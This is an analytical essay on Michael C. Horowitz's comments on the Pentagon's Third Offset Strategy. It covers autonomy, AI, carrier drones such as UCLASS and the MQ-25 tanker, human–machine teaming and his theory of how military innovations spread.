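# Michael C. Horowitz on the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy

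## The Third Offset strategy and Horowitz's place in the debate

The Third Offset strategy was an effort by the US Department of Defense, from 2014 to about 2018, to preserve American superiority in conventional (non-nuclear) war through autonomous systems, artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies. Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, led it until he left office in July 2017. An offset is an advantage, usually technological, that a country seeks in order to cancel an opponent's advantage of another kind, such as larger numbers. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, commented on the strategy while it was under way. He had already written a book on how new ways of fighting spread from one military to another. That subject was relevant to the strategy's main difficulty, which was that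 the Pentagon wanted a lead in technologies that private companies were developing and selling around the world.

### The two earlier offsets

Work and his colleagues counted two offsets before their own, both aimed at the Soviet Union. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Soviet ground forces in Europe far outnumbered those of the United States and its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In a joint appearance with a NATO general, published as *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015), Work said Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. The allies could not afford a force that large, and it would have been politically unacceptable. Eisenhower's New Look policy cut military manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United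 States had a large lead, to deter an invasion.

The United States found it easier to acquire nuclear weapons than to build an army that could fight alongside them. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's Joint History and Research Office, describes how the US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield in the 1950s and returned to more conventional ones by the early 1960s. Critics inside the Army thought the 1950s divisions were hard to command and too dependent on equipment not yet in service.

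The American nuclear advantage shrank as the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal. By the 1970s, the threat to answer a tank attack with nuclear weapons had lost much of its credibility because the Soviets could reply in kind. In 1973, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now called DARPA, began a Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, which recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", now called precision-guided munitions. Soviet plans called for attacking in successive waves, so that later waves could advance through any gap the first one opened. A DARPA project called Assault Breaker was meant to stop the later waves before they reached the front. Sensors on aircraft would find them, and ballistic missiles would scatter anti-tank munitions over them. Stealth aircraft were developed in the same period. By 1984, according to Work, the chief of the Soviet General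 Staff had concluded that such weapons could achieve the same effects as tactical nuclear weapons.

This account simplifies what happened. Gentile and colleagues point out that nobody in the 1950s spoke of a First Offset, and only a few officials used the word "offset" for the programme of the 1970s. Work picked up the idea in 2014 from a YouTube video of a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had played a lead role in developing stealth. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so neither offset faced the test its designers had in mind. American forces used the precision weapons against Iraq in 1991 and won within six weeks, but several analysts have objected that the Iraqi army was much weaker than the Soviet one. Speaking about the earlier offsets, Work told audiences, "We know it works," but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that Soviet leaders took both of them seriously.

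### What worried the Pentagon, and what Hagel announced

By 2014 other countries had precision weapons too. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Work (2015) gave two reasons the American lead was eroding. First, at least two large states, Russia and China, were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, and the technology was also reaching Iran and armed groups such as Hezbollah. Second, the Pentagon had spent 14 years focused on fighting insurgents and terrorists, and its weapons programme had been slow to adapt.

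Planners called the resulting problem anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), meaning missiles, sensors and other means of keeping an opponent's forces out of a region. Because the United States mostly fights far from home, its forces would first have to enter a theatre under long-range missile fire as dense and accurate as their own (anti-access), then fight there against equally advanced weapons (area denial). They would face cyber and electronic attack throughout. Work saw a preview in eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported that Russian-backed artillery struck within minutes of their using the radio, and where jamming of satellite navigation made Ukrainian drones crash. Gentile and colleagues report that American planners believed China and Russia were close to parity, but do not try to settle how close they really were.

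Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative on 15 November 2014, in a memorandum and a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, and said he expected it to grow into a third offset strategy. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) quotes the memorandum, which established "a broad, Department-wide initiative" to sustain military superiority and improve the Pentagon's business operations. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) lists the technologies he singled out: robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing. He conceded that the Pentagon did not dominate these fields and would need help from businesses and universities. Writing in Defense One (2014) shortly afterwards, Hagel cited Eisenhower's New Look and the planning programme of the 1970s as precedents.

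Work did most of the thinking behind the announcement. He had run CNAS for a year before becoming deputy secretary in May 2014, and had co-written a report there on preparing for war in a "robotic age". Once in office, he became convinced by a study from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, that autonomy should be central to any new offset. He also told allies that this offset would differ from the earlier ones because the United States now faced several possible opponents and could not expect to find one lasting advantage, and because private companies were driving the technology.

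### Work's five components

In the December 2015 speech, Work broke the strategy into five technological "building blocks". The first was learning machines, software that finds patterns in data and acts on them when a person would be too slow. His example of speed was Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which calculates where an incoming rocket will land and holds its fire if the rocket is heading for empty ground. Two DARPA programmes came closer to actual learning. When an American jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar signal, the crew used to return to base and wait for engineers to devise a response. The new software was supposed to devise one during the flight.

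Work used "human–machine collaboration" to mean a machine helping a person make a decision. He pointed to a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs using three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines playing alone. His military example was the F-35 fighter's helmet, which processes information from all around the aircraft and displays it in front of the pilot's eyes.

Assisted human operations give people the same kind of help with physical tasks. Work compared this help to a car's lane-departure warning and predicted that infantry would soon carry wearable electronics with combat apps and head-up displays. He distinguished assisted operations from "enhanced" human operations. He said adversaries were pursuing the latter and the United States still had a big decision to make about them.

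In human–machine combat teaming, the machine is a separate vehicle that carries out part of the mission. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together, and the Navy had done the same with its P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone. Existing uninhabited systems often needed several operators each, but Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm.

The remaining component was network-enabled, semi-autonomous weapons, built to keep working under cyber and electronic attack. For instance, engineers were modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS.

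Work then described how a network would join these pieces. In his example, seven missiles fly at a group of ships, and one climbs high to watch how the ships defend themselves. It reports a defence it has not seen before, a learning machine suggests a response, and a commander approves a software change for the next seven missiles. The network was still a hypothesis, unlike the drone pairings and the F-35 helmet, and Work admitted there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon that anyone could perfect it or protect it from attack.

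People were to keep the decision to use lethal force. In Eliason (2017), *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Work allowed an exception for mainly defensive tasks, such as cyber defence and probably missile defence, where attacks come too fast for a human to respond. He also conjectured that authoritarian governments would trust their own people less and automate more, and could cite Soviet plans for a fully automated strike system as support.

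Work insisted that the strategy was about more than equipment. Technology, he said in December 2015, is "never, never the final answer", because a military has to build it into new units and new ways of operating. His model was the period between the world wars, when every major power had access to radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. This argument comes close to Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, the money and organisational ability a military needs to take up an innovation. But such a broad view also made the strategy hard to define. Michèle Flournoy, who then headed CNAS, warned at the January 2015 event that the term could come to mean all things to all people. A year later CNAS's *Sustaining the Third Offset in the Next Administration* (2016) praised the Pentagon's start but complained that its descriptions of the strategy ranged from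 game-changing technology to A2/AD to innovation in general.

Work was also inconsistent about how long a lead might last. He told the December audience not to count on a lasting advantage, since other countries would follow quickly, and a few minutes later asked Congress to help "maintain a lasting advantage". He was clearer in a later book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*. There he accepted that even the first military to exploit AI might not keep its lead for as long as the earlier offsets had lasted, because AI is a dual-use technology, with civilian as well as military uses. The Pentagon would therefore always have to be preparing the "offset after next".

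### Money, resistance and the end of the label

The sums were small by Pentagon standards. Work told Eliason that the department had put about $25 billion into new demonstrations and capabilities over fiscal years 2016 to 2018. That was between one and two per cent of its spending, which ran at around $600 billion a year. The 2017 budget had no line for the Third Offset, so any total depends on what one counts.

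Much of the effort went into offices and procedures. Gentile and colleagues describe a senior panel, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which met quarterly to press the services and agencies for progress, and a working group of colonels and civilian officials known as the Breakfast Club. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, saw its budget rise from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Its best-known project adapted the Navy's SM-6 air-defence missile to attack ships. The Defense Innovation Unit–Experimental (DIUx) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from commercial firms, and eventually signed contracts in about 60 days. One $1.5 million project gave Navy commandos a small drone that could map a room before anyone entered it. The project was quick and useful but far from enough to offset Chinese missiles. DIUx's second director,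 Raj Shah, argued that the main gain was showing the Pentagon it could buy differently.

Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, used machine learning to sort through drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. It was the strategy's clearest military use of AI. It also showed the risk of depending on commercial firms. Employees at Google, one of the contractors, protested against taking part in the "business of war," and the company became reluctant to continue.

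The armed services resisted the strategy most strongly because they feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who had dealt with the strategy for the Navy, told the RAND researchers that the Navy accepted the case for modernisation but still had to run its existing fleet. Others had heard similar promises in the 1990s and planned to wait for this strategy to pass. One of Work's aides estimated that only about a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the strategy at first.

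The label fell out of use soon after Work left office. James Mattis, who became secretary of defense in January 2017, saw the Third Offset as a way to get new capabilities, not as a strategy. Patrick Shanahan, who replaced Work that July, chaired the senior panel only once, and it held its last meeting in mid-2018. Parts of the programme, including Maven, continued. DIUx became permanent, as the Strategic Capabilities Office already had, and dropped "Experimental" from its name. The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with other states ahead of terrorism and named AI and autonomy among the most important technologies.

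Gentile and colleagues therefore judge that the Third Offset succeeded as a set of ideas, but grant that in its lifetime it produced no capability that offset China's or Russia's. The second judgement is better supported, because their case for influence relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the effort. Several of those people saw the 2018 document as proof of their own success, and Gentile and colleagues concede that nobody can show a direct link.

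### Horowitz: an outside scholar with inside ties

Horowitz came to this debate through his research. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines why some governments adopt military innovations and others do not, and how that affects the balance of power between them. According to Penn Today's *A Penn Professor's Year at the Pentagon Informs His Teaching*, he spent 2013 on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship in the Force Development Office, part of the Pentagon's policy office. There he supported the drafting of the Quadrennial Defense Review, the department's periodic statement of strategy, and reviewed policy on uninhabited aircraft. Work later presented the Third Offset as fully in line with the 2014 edition of that review.

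After that year, Horowitz was warier of advice from outsiders. He found that someone inside had usually already had the same idea, and that the ideas were "just really hard to implement". In one meeting, he urged a particular investment in uninhabited aircraft. A colleague listed the reasons the department had not made it, but Horowitz still thought he was right.

Horowitz's ties to the Pentagon continued through the years of the strategy. According to his August 2024 CV, he was a paid consultant to its policy office from 2014 to 2017 and to the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, in 2017. He had been a non-resident fellow at CNAS from 2007 to 2009, and he returned as an adjunct senior fellow in 2014, the year Work left as its head to become deputy secretary of defense. Horowitz was a university professor during the Third Offset and held a senior Pentagon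 post only later, from 2022 to 2024. He lists no seat on Work's panel or in the Breakfast Club in his CV and does not give the subject of his consulting, so the consulting and CNAS posts are evidence that he had access, but not that he helped design the strategy.

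## What Horowitz said about the strategy, 2014–2018

Horowitz appears never to have written a full assessment of the Third Offset. He commented on it in passing, while discussing aircraft carriers, ground forces in the Pacific or AI. In his spoken testimony to Congress in 2016 and his articles from 2017 and 2018, he names the strategy in five sentences and a footnote. Another article, published in May 2014, six months before Hagel's announcement, deals with much the same problem.

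Interviews from these years add little. On 8 December 2014, about three weeks after Hagel's speech, the defence magazine War on the Rocks published a short video interview with Horowitz (2014), *The Past and the Future of Offset Strategies*, without a transcript. In a written interview from about 2016, Zenko's *Ten Whats With...Michael Horowitz*, he said the United States would have to draw on its "significant human capital" and new technologies to stay ahead of China. That is close to the premise of the Third Offset, but he did not mention the strategy by name. In June 2016 he appeared on KERA's radio programme *The Future Of Killer Robots*, which was about the ethics of autonomous weapons and whether to ban them.

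### A warning before the announcement

Horowitz wrote *The Looming Robotics Gap* (2014) for Foreign Policy magazine, and CNAS also posted it. He began with the X-47B, an experimental American drone that landed itself on an aircraft carrier in summer 2013. Four months later, China announced the first flight of a similar-looking aircraft, the Sharp Sword. The United States still led the world in military robotics, with about 11,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots in use. But the Pentagon's investment in the field was projected to fall by more than 33 per cent that year, while China and more than 15 other countries were developing their own robots.

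These figures are a weak measure of a lead, because a count of machines leaves out what each can do and a single year's fall in spending may not become a trend. Horowitz's argument depends more on where the technology was coming from and who might resist it.

Google had recently bought Boston Dynamics, which made walking robots, and the AI company DeepMind, with commercial markets in mind. Horowitz expected such work to have military uses too, since software for a self-driving car might help someone design a remotely driven tank. He had worked with CNAS on a poll of 400 defence experts. Nearly three-quarters of them expected commercial companies' technological influence on defence to grow significantly by 2030. The poll measured only expert opinion, but it suggests that Hagel was repeating a common view when he conceded in November that the Pentagon did not dominate these fields.

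Horowitz thought the greatest threat to the American lead might come from inside the Pentagon. A bomb-disposal robot fills a niche, but robots that take on a service's central tasks affect whom it recruits, trains and promotes, which gives its leaders reason to object. All but one of the Air Force's chiefs of staff had flown fighters or bombers, and in 2012 the service had dropped the MQ-X, the planned successor to its armed Reaper drone. The Army was reluctant to replace soldiers with robots, especially in jobs that involved firing weapons. Less than one per cent of American spending on uninhabited systems went to ground vehicles.

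Horowitz asked for more money for research and testing, more experiments, and better use of commercial inventions. He was encouraged that the Senate had just confirmed Work as deputy secretary, but thought Work's effect on the Pentagon's priorities was still "up in the air". Most of the Third Offset's later promises are already in this article, but they should not count as an independent prediction, because Horowitz had contributed to Work's own thinking. Four months earlier, Work and Brimley (2014) had thanked him for "critical insights" during the drafting of *20YY*, the CNAS report on robotic warfare.

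Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous systems policy at the Pentagon before joining CNAS, took up the warning that July in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014). He blamed "hidebound cultures and entrenched bureaucracies" more than commercial competition or shrinking budgets. Horowitz had made nearly the same claim, qualified with "may," but Scharre had better evidence from comparing two services that flew almost the same aircraft.

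The Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator look alike and use the same underlying technology. Enlisted soldiers operated the Gray Eagle from a console, and it took off and landed by itself. Officers in flight suits flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit. The Air Force was happy to fly from the United States but resisted letting one person control several aircraft, even after Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to the idea in 2010. The Army accepted one person controlling several aircraft but insisted on sending its operators to the war zone. For every operator deployed, it needed about two more at home to rotate in, and it would not let them fly missions from home.

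Scharre attributed the pattern to professional identity, which for soldiers meant deploying and for pilots meant flying. General conservatism would not explain why each service accepted what the other refused. He conceded that the Army also had a practical motive, a reasonable fear of losing its drones to the Air Force. He estimated that only one in 20 dollars for research, development and procurement went to uninhabited systems, despite the many Pentagon documents praising them.

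### Advice to Congress and the carrier drone

Horowitz next commented on the strategy in detail on 11 February 2016, when he testified to a House subcommittee on seapower about the future of carrier aviation. Work had been promoting the strategy for more than a year by then. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Carrier Air Wing and the Future of Naval Aviation* (2016). Horowitz told members there was good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders "get it", and cited the Third Offset "that Deputy Secretary Work has advocated" and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter's interest in swarms of very small drones. He said there was "a lot to like", but that Congress would have to watch closely, especially with a new administration due the following year.

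Horowitz credited senior officials with the right attitude to uninhabited aircraft, but he did not assess the strategy as a whole. His warning about the succession was sound, since the label disappeared quickly after Work left.

Horowitz based the rest of his advice on the danger to carriers, which he thought was arguably greater than at any time since the Second World War because of Chinese ballistic missiles and the spread of anti-ship cruise missiles. One remedy was to buy more and better munitions, which tend to be neglected in budgets. The new Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile would let aircraft attack from further away, but by one estimate each would cost $2 million. Horowitz suggested larger orders to lower the price, and cheaper weapons using commercial robotics that could overwhelm a ship's defences by numbers.

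He also suggested adding some smaller carriers, so that the Navy would depend less on a few large ones. Each would hold fewer aircraft, but one piloted plane might direct several remotely piloted ones, much as in Work's human–machine combat teaming. The chairman, Randy Forbes, objected that the Navy had studied small carriers "over and over again" and rejected them. He argued that a small carrier needs the same protection as a large one, and that the Navy would need more of them to put the same number of planes in the air. Horowitz replied that spreading the risk makes sense once a navy may lose ships in battle. He admitted it would be expensive and did not answer the point about protection.

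His remaining subject was the Navy's Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike vehicle, or UCLASS, the drone that was supposed to follow the X-47B. In 2014 it was, according to Horowitz, the only armed drone the American military was developing, and the Navy had spent almost two years arguing over how capable to make it. It could be something like a Reaper that landed on ships, good for watching and attacking terrorists, or a much more expensive aircraft that evaded air defences and carried a sizeable load of weapons. By early 2016 the Navy was turning UCLASS into a tanker to refuel piloted aircraft in flight.

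Horowitz told the subcommittee this might be good news. A tanker would give the Navy practice in operating drones from a carrier, and an armed aircraft could come next. He feared the Navy would stop at the tanker. He saw the most to gain from drones on long strike missions against a well-defended coast, because a drone can stay in the air longer than a pilot can endure and has nobody aboard who could be killed. A tanker also extends range, but by refueling piloted fighters, so it leaves the fighter pilot's job unchanged. Earlier in his testimony, Horowitz had described how the Royal Navy saw its first aircraft carriers as a way to spot targets for battleships. Using drones only to refuel fighters could be the same mistake.

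Joe Courtney, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked about timing. Horowitz said the main risk was that the Navy might take so long to buy the tanker, and then to feel comfortable with it, that "25 years later" it would still have made no real progress.

The other two witnesses made the tanker look more reasonable. Seth Cropsey of the Hudson Institute pointed out that carriers had lost their own refuelling aircraft and partly depended on Air Force tankers flying from vulnerable land bases. He wanted a drone tanker first. Robert Rubel, a retired naval aviator, wanted several kinds of drone, including a tanker and a strike aircraft. The Navy therefore needed a tanker, and its choice alone does not prove that pilots were protecting their jobs.

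Horowitz was less patient two years later. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gave the "failure to fund the X-47B drone" as an example of bureaucratic resistance to a disruptive technology. This wording is loose, because the X-47B was a test aircraft, as he had written in 2014, and the Navy had instead passed over an armed drone derived from it. He also did not trace how the Navy reached its decision, so cost or the shortage of tankers could explain it just as well as resistance.

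The tanker, now called the MQ-25A Stingray, has been slow to arrive. D'Urso's *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) reports that the first flight took place on 25 April 2026 and that approval for production was announced in May. In September the Navy gave Boeing a $562 million contract for three aircraft, bringing the total under contract to 14. It expects the first deliveries from that order in 2029. In October a ship at sea controlled an MQ-25 thousands of miles away, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Ship Operates Boeing MQ-25 From Afar In New Test* (2026). In November the Navy and Boeing were still preparing to send one to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* (2026).

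Horowitz was right to worry about delay. More than 13 years after the X-47B's landing, the Navy was still preparing its successor, the MQ-25 tanker, for a carrier. It is still unclear whether the tanker will lead to a strike drone. Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) describes scale models of the aircraft carrying Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles, the same weapon Horowitz had recommended to Congress. The programme is considering wider roles for the tanker, but showing an armed model at a trade show does not mean an armed version will enter service soon. The Navy's stated purpose for the MQ-25 remains refuelling, which will free its Super Hornet fighters from that work.

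### The bet on people working with machines

Horowitz stated the purpose of the Third Offset most clearly in a talk to an Army audience on 23 May 2017, which he adapted for War on the Rocks as *The Future of War is Fast Approaching in the Pacific* (Horowitz 2017). The talk was mainly about multi-domain battle, an Army and Marine Corps concept in which land forces might, for example, sink ships. Horowitz said soldiers would have to make more decisions, faster, and he agreed with Work that technology should relieve some of that load.

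Horowitz wrote that the "bet behind the third offset strategy" was that people teamed with machines would provide "greater effectiveness and reliability than pure reliance on algorithms". He thought this bet was often misunderstood. The American military has well-trained people, and teaming makes use of them. An opponent that hands everything to software gives up that advantage. People would keep control of strategy, the rules of engagement and decisions on the use of force, because machines "can't make complex decisions".

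"Bet" is a fair word for human-machine teaming, since Horowitz cited no trial in which teams had beaten machines working alone. He pointed out that precision targeting and automated defences already made land forces faster and more accurate. That is evidence that machines help people, but the bet also requires that people keep adding something to the machines. Whether they do may differ between planning a campaign and shooting down a missile, and may change over time. His remark about complex decisions was a judgement on the machines of 2017, and the performance case for teaming gets weaker as software improves. Horowitz also argued for keeping people accountable for the use of force, which does not depend on performance.

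In December 2015, shortly after Work's speech on the five components, a critic had already disputed this picture of the strategy in a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The critic argued that Work wanted "nonhuman agents to make decisions on and in the battlespace". A person picks the target for a precision-guided weapon, but the critic argued that autonomous weapons pick their own and would be better called "deciding munitions" than smarter smart bombs.

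Horowitz did not mention the post in 2017, but his account of the bet amounts to a reply. He described what the Pentagon said it wanted more accurately than the post's author did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that Work told an Air Force audience the whole effort aimed to enhance and accelerate human control of forces, not replace it. The post's author did not discuss the human–machine teaming that made up most of Work's list.

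The reply is weaker on what the technology would do in practice. Work himself allowed machines to act alone in cyber defence and probably missile defence. Horowitz reserved "the strategy and higher-level choices" for people, which leaves it unclear who makes the lower-level ones, such as which of several ships a missile should hit once a commander has approved the attack. He also wrote that there was no "magical line" between existing systems and the next generation of autonomy, and that small changes could add up. He meant this to be reassuring, but it supports the critic, because if control can pass to machines in small steps, anyone who promises to keep humans in charge needs to specify where those steps will stop.

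Speed is another difficulty. Horowitz expected forces to fight "at machine speed", and a commander with seconds to approve a machine's proposal may have no real chance to judge it. In his interview with Zenko, he had offered a different reassurance, that "militaries want weapons they can control". That is a real incentive, but Horowitz acknowledged in 2018 that countries' fear of falling behind their rivals would push them to develop and deploy AI quickly. He also left autonomous weapons that select their own targets to future research. His argument therefore answers the charge that the Third Offset set out to remove people from war, but does not settle how much people would still decide.

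The post's author also complained that offsetting Russia and China "is not a strategy. It is a countermeasure." Without a clear goal, he or she argued, the Pentagon could not know which technologies to develop. At the 2016 hearing, Cropsey similarly called proposals about the carrier air wing "speculative exercises" unless a strategy came first. Horowitz agreed that machines should be "used in the service of strategy". But his comments on the Third Offset are about how to stay ahead, and he did not specify which political aims the lead was supposed to serve.

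### Rhetoric and budgets

In May 2018, the Texas National Security Review published Horowitz's article on AI and the balance of power. Work had left the Pentagon by then, and Horowitz was more critical of how people there talked. He complained that the rhetoric of the Third Offset sometimes made AI "seem like a munition". Horowitz classed AI as a general-purpose enabling technology that improves many others, like electricity or the combustion engine. For example, the same kind of image recognition can label holiday photographs or search drone video.

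The complaint is only partly fair to Work, whose December 2015 examples included a jamming system and a pilot's helmet as well as guided bombs. It still matters because the two kinds of technology require different preparation. A military can buy a better missile and give it to the units that fired the old one, but it may have to change its recruitment, training and promotion to get the most from an enabling technology.

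Horowitz argued that AI projects are easier to adopt when they take nothing away from a high-status profession. Project Maven, the programme that sorted drone video, was relatively easy to adopt for this reason. He expected far more opposition to a plan to replace small numbers of excellent piloted aircraft with large numbers of cheap drones. If he was right, early successes like Maven would be a poor guide to how the Pentagon would treat the most important changes.

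At the end of the article, Horowitz compared what American leaders said about AI with what they bought, and called the result "a mixed bag". He counted DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office, DIUx and experiments in the lower ranks as hopeful signs. He wrote that senior leaders were taking the challenge seriously, "from discussions of the 'Third Offset' to 'Multi-Domain Battle'". But he judged that the talk about AI and robotics was well ahead of the spending.

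He gave no budget totals to support that judgement, and no figure for his claim that China was spending "much more" than the United States on AI research. His evidence was the Navy's decision to spend its money on the MQ-25, a tanker to support piloted aircraft such as the F-35, instead of an armed, potentially stealthy drone. He wrote that if the American military fell behind in the coming decades, people might look back on that decision as "the canary in the coal mine". He added that much more than one programme would determine AI's effect on international politics.

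The example does not quite fit the claim. The MQ-25 taxis, takes off, flies and lands autonomously, so the Navy was choosing between two uninhabited aircraft. Its decision is evidence of which jobs it would give to a drone, but weak evidence of how much the Pentagon was spending on AI. To assess that, Horowitz would have needed a figure for total spending and some idea of how much would have been enough.

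The 33 per cent fall Horowitz reported in 2014 was only a projection for robotics in one year. In the 2017 article, he wrote that the Trump administration's first budget request included about $300 million more for the Strategic Capabilities Office, which he thought "could represent progress". He called the proposed rise in research funding a start, but said the request as a whole would not make up for years of underinvestment in new equipment for the ground forces. He also wanted cheaper ways to fight, and mentioned an American partner that had reportedly used a Patriot missile, costing about $3 million, to shoot down a small commercial drone.

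Together, these figures support a weaker version of his complaint, that the Pentagon was putting money into new technology but the services were still reluctant to let it displace the aircraft and units they valued most. He still made the stronger complaint in an October 2020 talk, summarised by NSI (2020), where he listed the gap between rhetoric about innovation and action on it as a risk to American conventional superiority.

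## Whether a technological lead lasts: his theory and the evidence

Horowitz's concern about the services' reluctance came from a theory he had set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* in 2010. He argued that copying another state's military technology can be expensive and disruptive, and that the expense and disruption affect both how fast an innovation spreads and who gains from it. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international politics, had suggested that states copy each other's military technology quickly. If Horowitz was right, the Pentagon could estimate how long a lead in AI would last by asking what others would need to catch up.

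### Adoption capacity theory

The theory applies to major military innovations, meaning changes in how a military organises and fights. In his 2018 article on AI, Horowitz explains it through financial and organisational costs. The financial cost depends partly on the price of the hardware. Large aircraft carriers, for example, are so expensive that only rich and powerful states buy them.

Whether a lead lasts also depends on who else wants the technology. When a technology has civilian uses, companies pay for much of the development, sell the results abroad and copy each other, so militaries everywhere can get the technology sooner. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops much faster. But businesses wanted to ship goods quickly, so they built dense networks in many countries, and no army could keep an advantage in railways.

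The organisational cost is how much a military must change to use the innovation well. It is high when the innovation changes what the organisation sees as its main task, or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together, and other armies then had to reorganise to catch up.

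Horowitz's theory predicts who will benefit from an innovation based on how much money and reorganisation it requires. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits spreads fast, and its first user gains little. An expensive one that is easy to absorb spreads among rich states and tends to help those already ahead. Newcomers do best when an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, because they have less to give up. When an innovation requires a lot of both, few states succeed in adopting it, and those that do can keep their advantage for a long time.

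The organisational demands of an innovation are harder to measure than its financial cost. Horowitz expects militaries to adapt more easily if they are young, spend heavily on research and define their main task broadly. An analyst can check some of this in advance, but may not know how flexible a military is until it has tried to change. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture can become circular in this way, and his own theory could too.

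### The aircraft carrier

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. Treating the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own would have made battleships less important, along with the admirals who had built their careers on them. Britain could afford carriers, but using them well required difficult organisational change.

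According to Horowitz, the United States and Japan were rising naval powers with less invested in the battleship, so they found it easier to see the carrier's independent striking power. But he wrote in his 2017 article that the carrier warfare of the Second World War still took two decades of table-top games and real-world experiments to develop.

Even after everyone knew what carriers were for, most countries could not copy them. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover its aircraft, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China had been working on carrier operations for two decades by 2018, and Horowitz thought it was only starting to become competent.

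This is what the theory predicts when the financial and organizational demands are both high. However, Horowitz had already used carriers in the book that introduced the theory, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a test. He warned that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake of inventing a technology and then watching others use it better.

### Stealth, image recognition and a $3 million missile

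Stealth is expensive, complicated and useful only to a military, so the theory predicts that it will spread slowly.

Image recognition, by contrast, has so many civilian uses that companies with no interest in war pay for much of the research. Training the algorithm takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy. Horowitz compares the remotely piloted Reaper drone with an imagined version that flies itself. The two would look the same from the outside because only their software would differ.

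Image recognition also requires little organisational change, at least when it is used to sort drone video, as in Project Maven. The theory therefore predicts that it will spread quickly and give its first user only a short advantage. That is a problem for the Third Offset, because if the Pentagon found Maven easy to adopt, other militaries will probably find similar software easy to adopt too. A longer lead is more likely to come from changes that most militaries would resist, such as a shift to swarms of drones.

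In practice the contrast is less sharp. Military software has to keep working while an enemy tries to jam, fool or hack it, which is seldom a concern for a photo-sorting app. Horowitz also noted that algorithms need large amounts of real-world data. The United States had years of drone video from its own wars, and a rival could not get such footage from a photo-sharing company.

Horowitz made a broader claim in June 2017, writing that commercial markets would make Third Offset technologies "spread faster than the key technologies of the past generation", such as stealth and precision guidance. The newer technologies include AI, robotics, 3D printing, cyber capabilities and directed energy (lasers and similar weapons). He did not compare actual rates of spread. The claim is plausible for robotics and 3D printing, which have large civilian markets, but weaker for directed-energy weapons, which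 have few civilian buyers.

He expected rivals to catch up sooner each time the United States innovated, so the country would have to produce new equipment faster and in larger numbers. He also expected more countries to be able to build A2/AD defences. Armed groups were already modifying commercial drones to threaten ground troops.

His most striking example was a Patriot missile reportedly fired at a quadcopter of the kind sold on Amazon. Even if the drone cost $3,000, the $3 million missile cost a thousand times as much. A defender might accept that price once to protect something valuable, but an attacker could easily send more quadcopters than the defender has missiles. The example is good evidence that cheap commercial technology can strain an advanced military, but it is not evidence about AI, because a quadcopter flown by a person would cause the same problem.

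### Two scenarios for military AI

By 2018 Horowitz was more cautious. In his article on AI that year, he described two ways military AI might spread and did not choose between them.

In one scenario, the algorithms that militaries need are close to those that companies develop for civilian customers. Many companies also publish their work, as Google did when it released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or follow closely behind, and their governments could turn to them for help, so the first-mover advantage would shrink. Horowitz thinks this would resemble the competition in steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900, which involved many countries, more than the space race, which involved two governments.

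If advanced militaries all had AI of similar quality, they might compete on quantity again, with large numbers of cheap machines. They would also compete on how well they used those machines. Horowitz's extreme example is the Battle of France in 1940, which Germany won with much the same kinds of equipment as its opponents. One side could therefore gain a decisive advantage even if the technology spread quickly.

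In the other scenario, the most valuable military AI has no close civilian equivalent. Horowitz's example is an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would have to steal it or imitate what they could observe. The computing power needed to train such systems might also be too expensive for all but the richest countries and companies. The lead would last longer, and the competition would mostly be among today's leading militaries, such as those of the United States, China and Russia.

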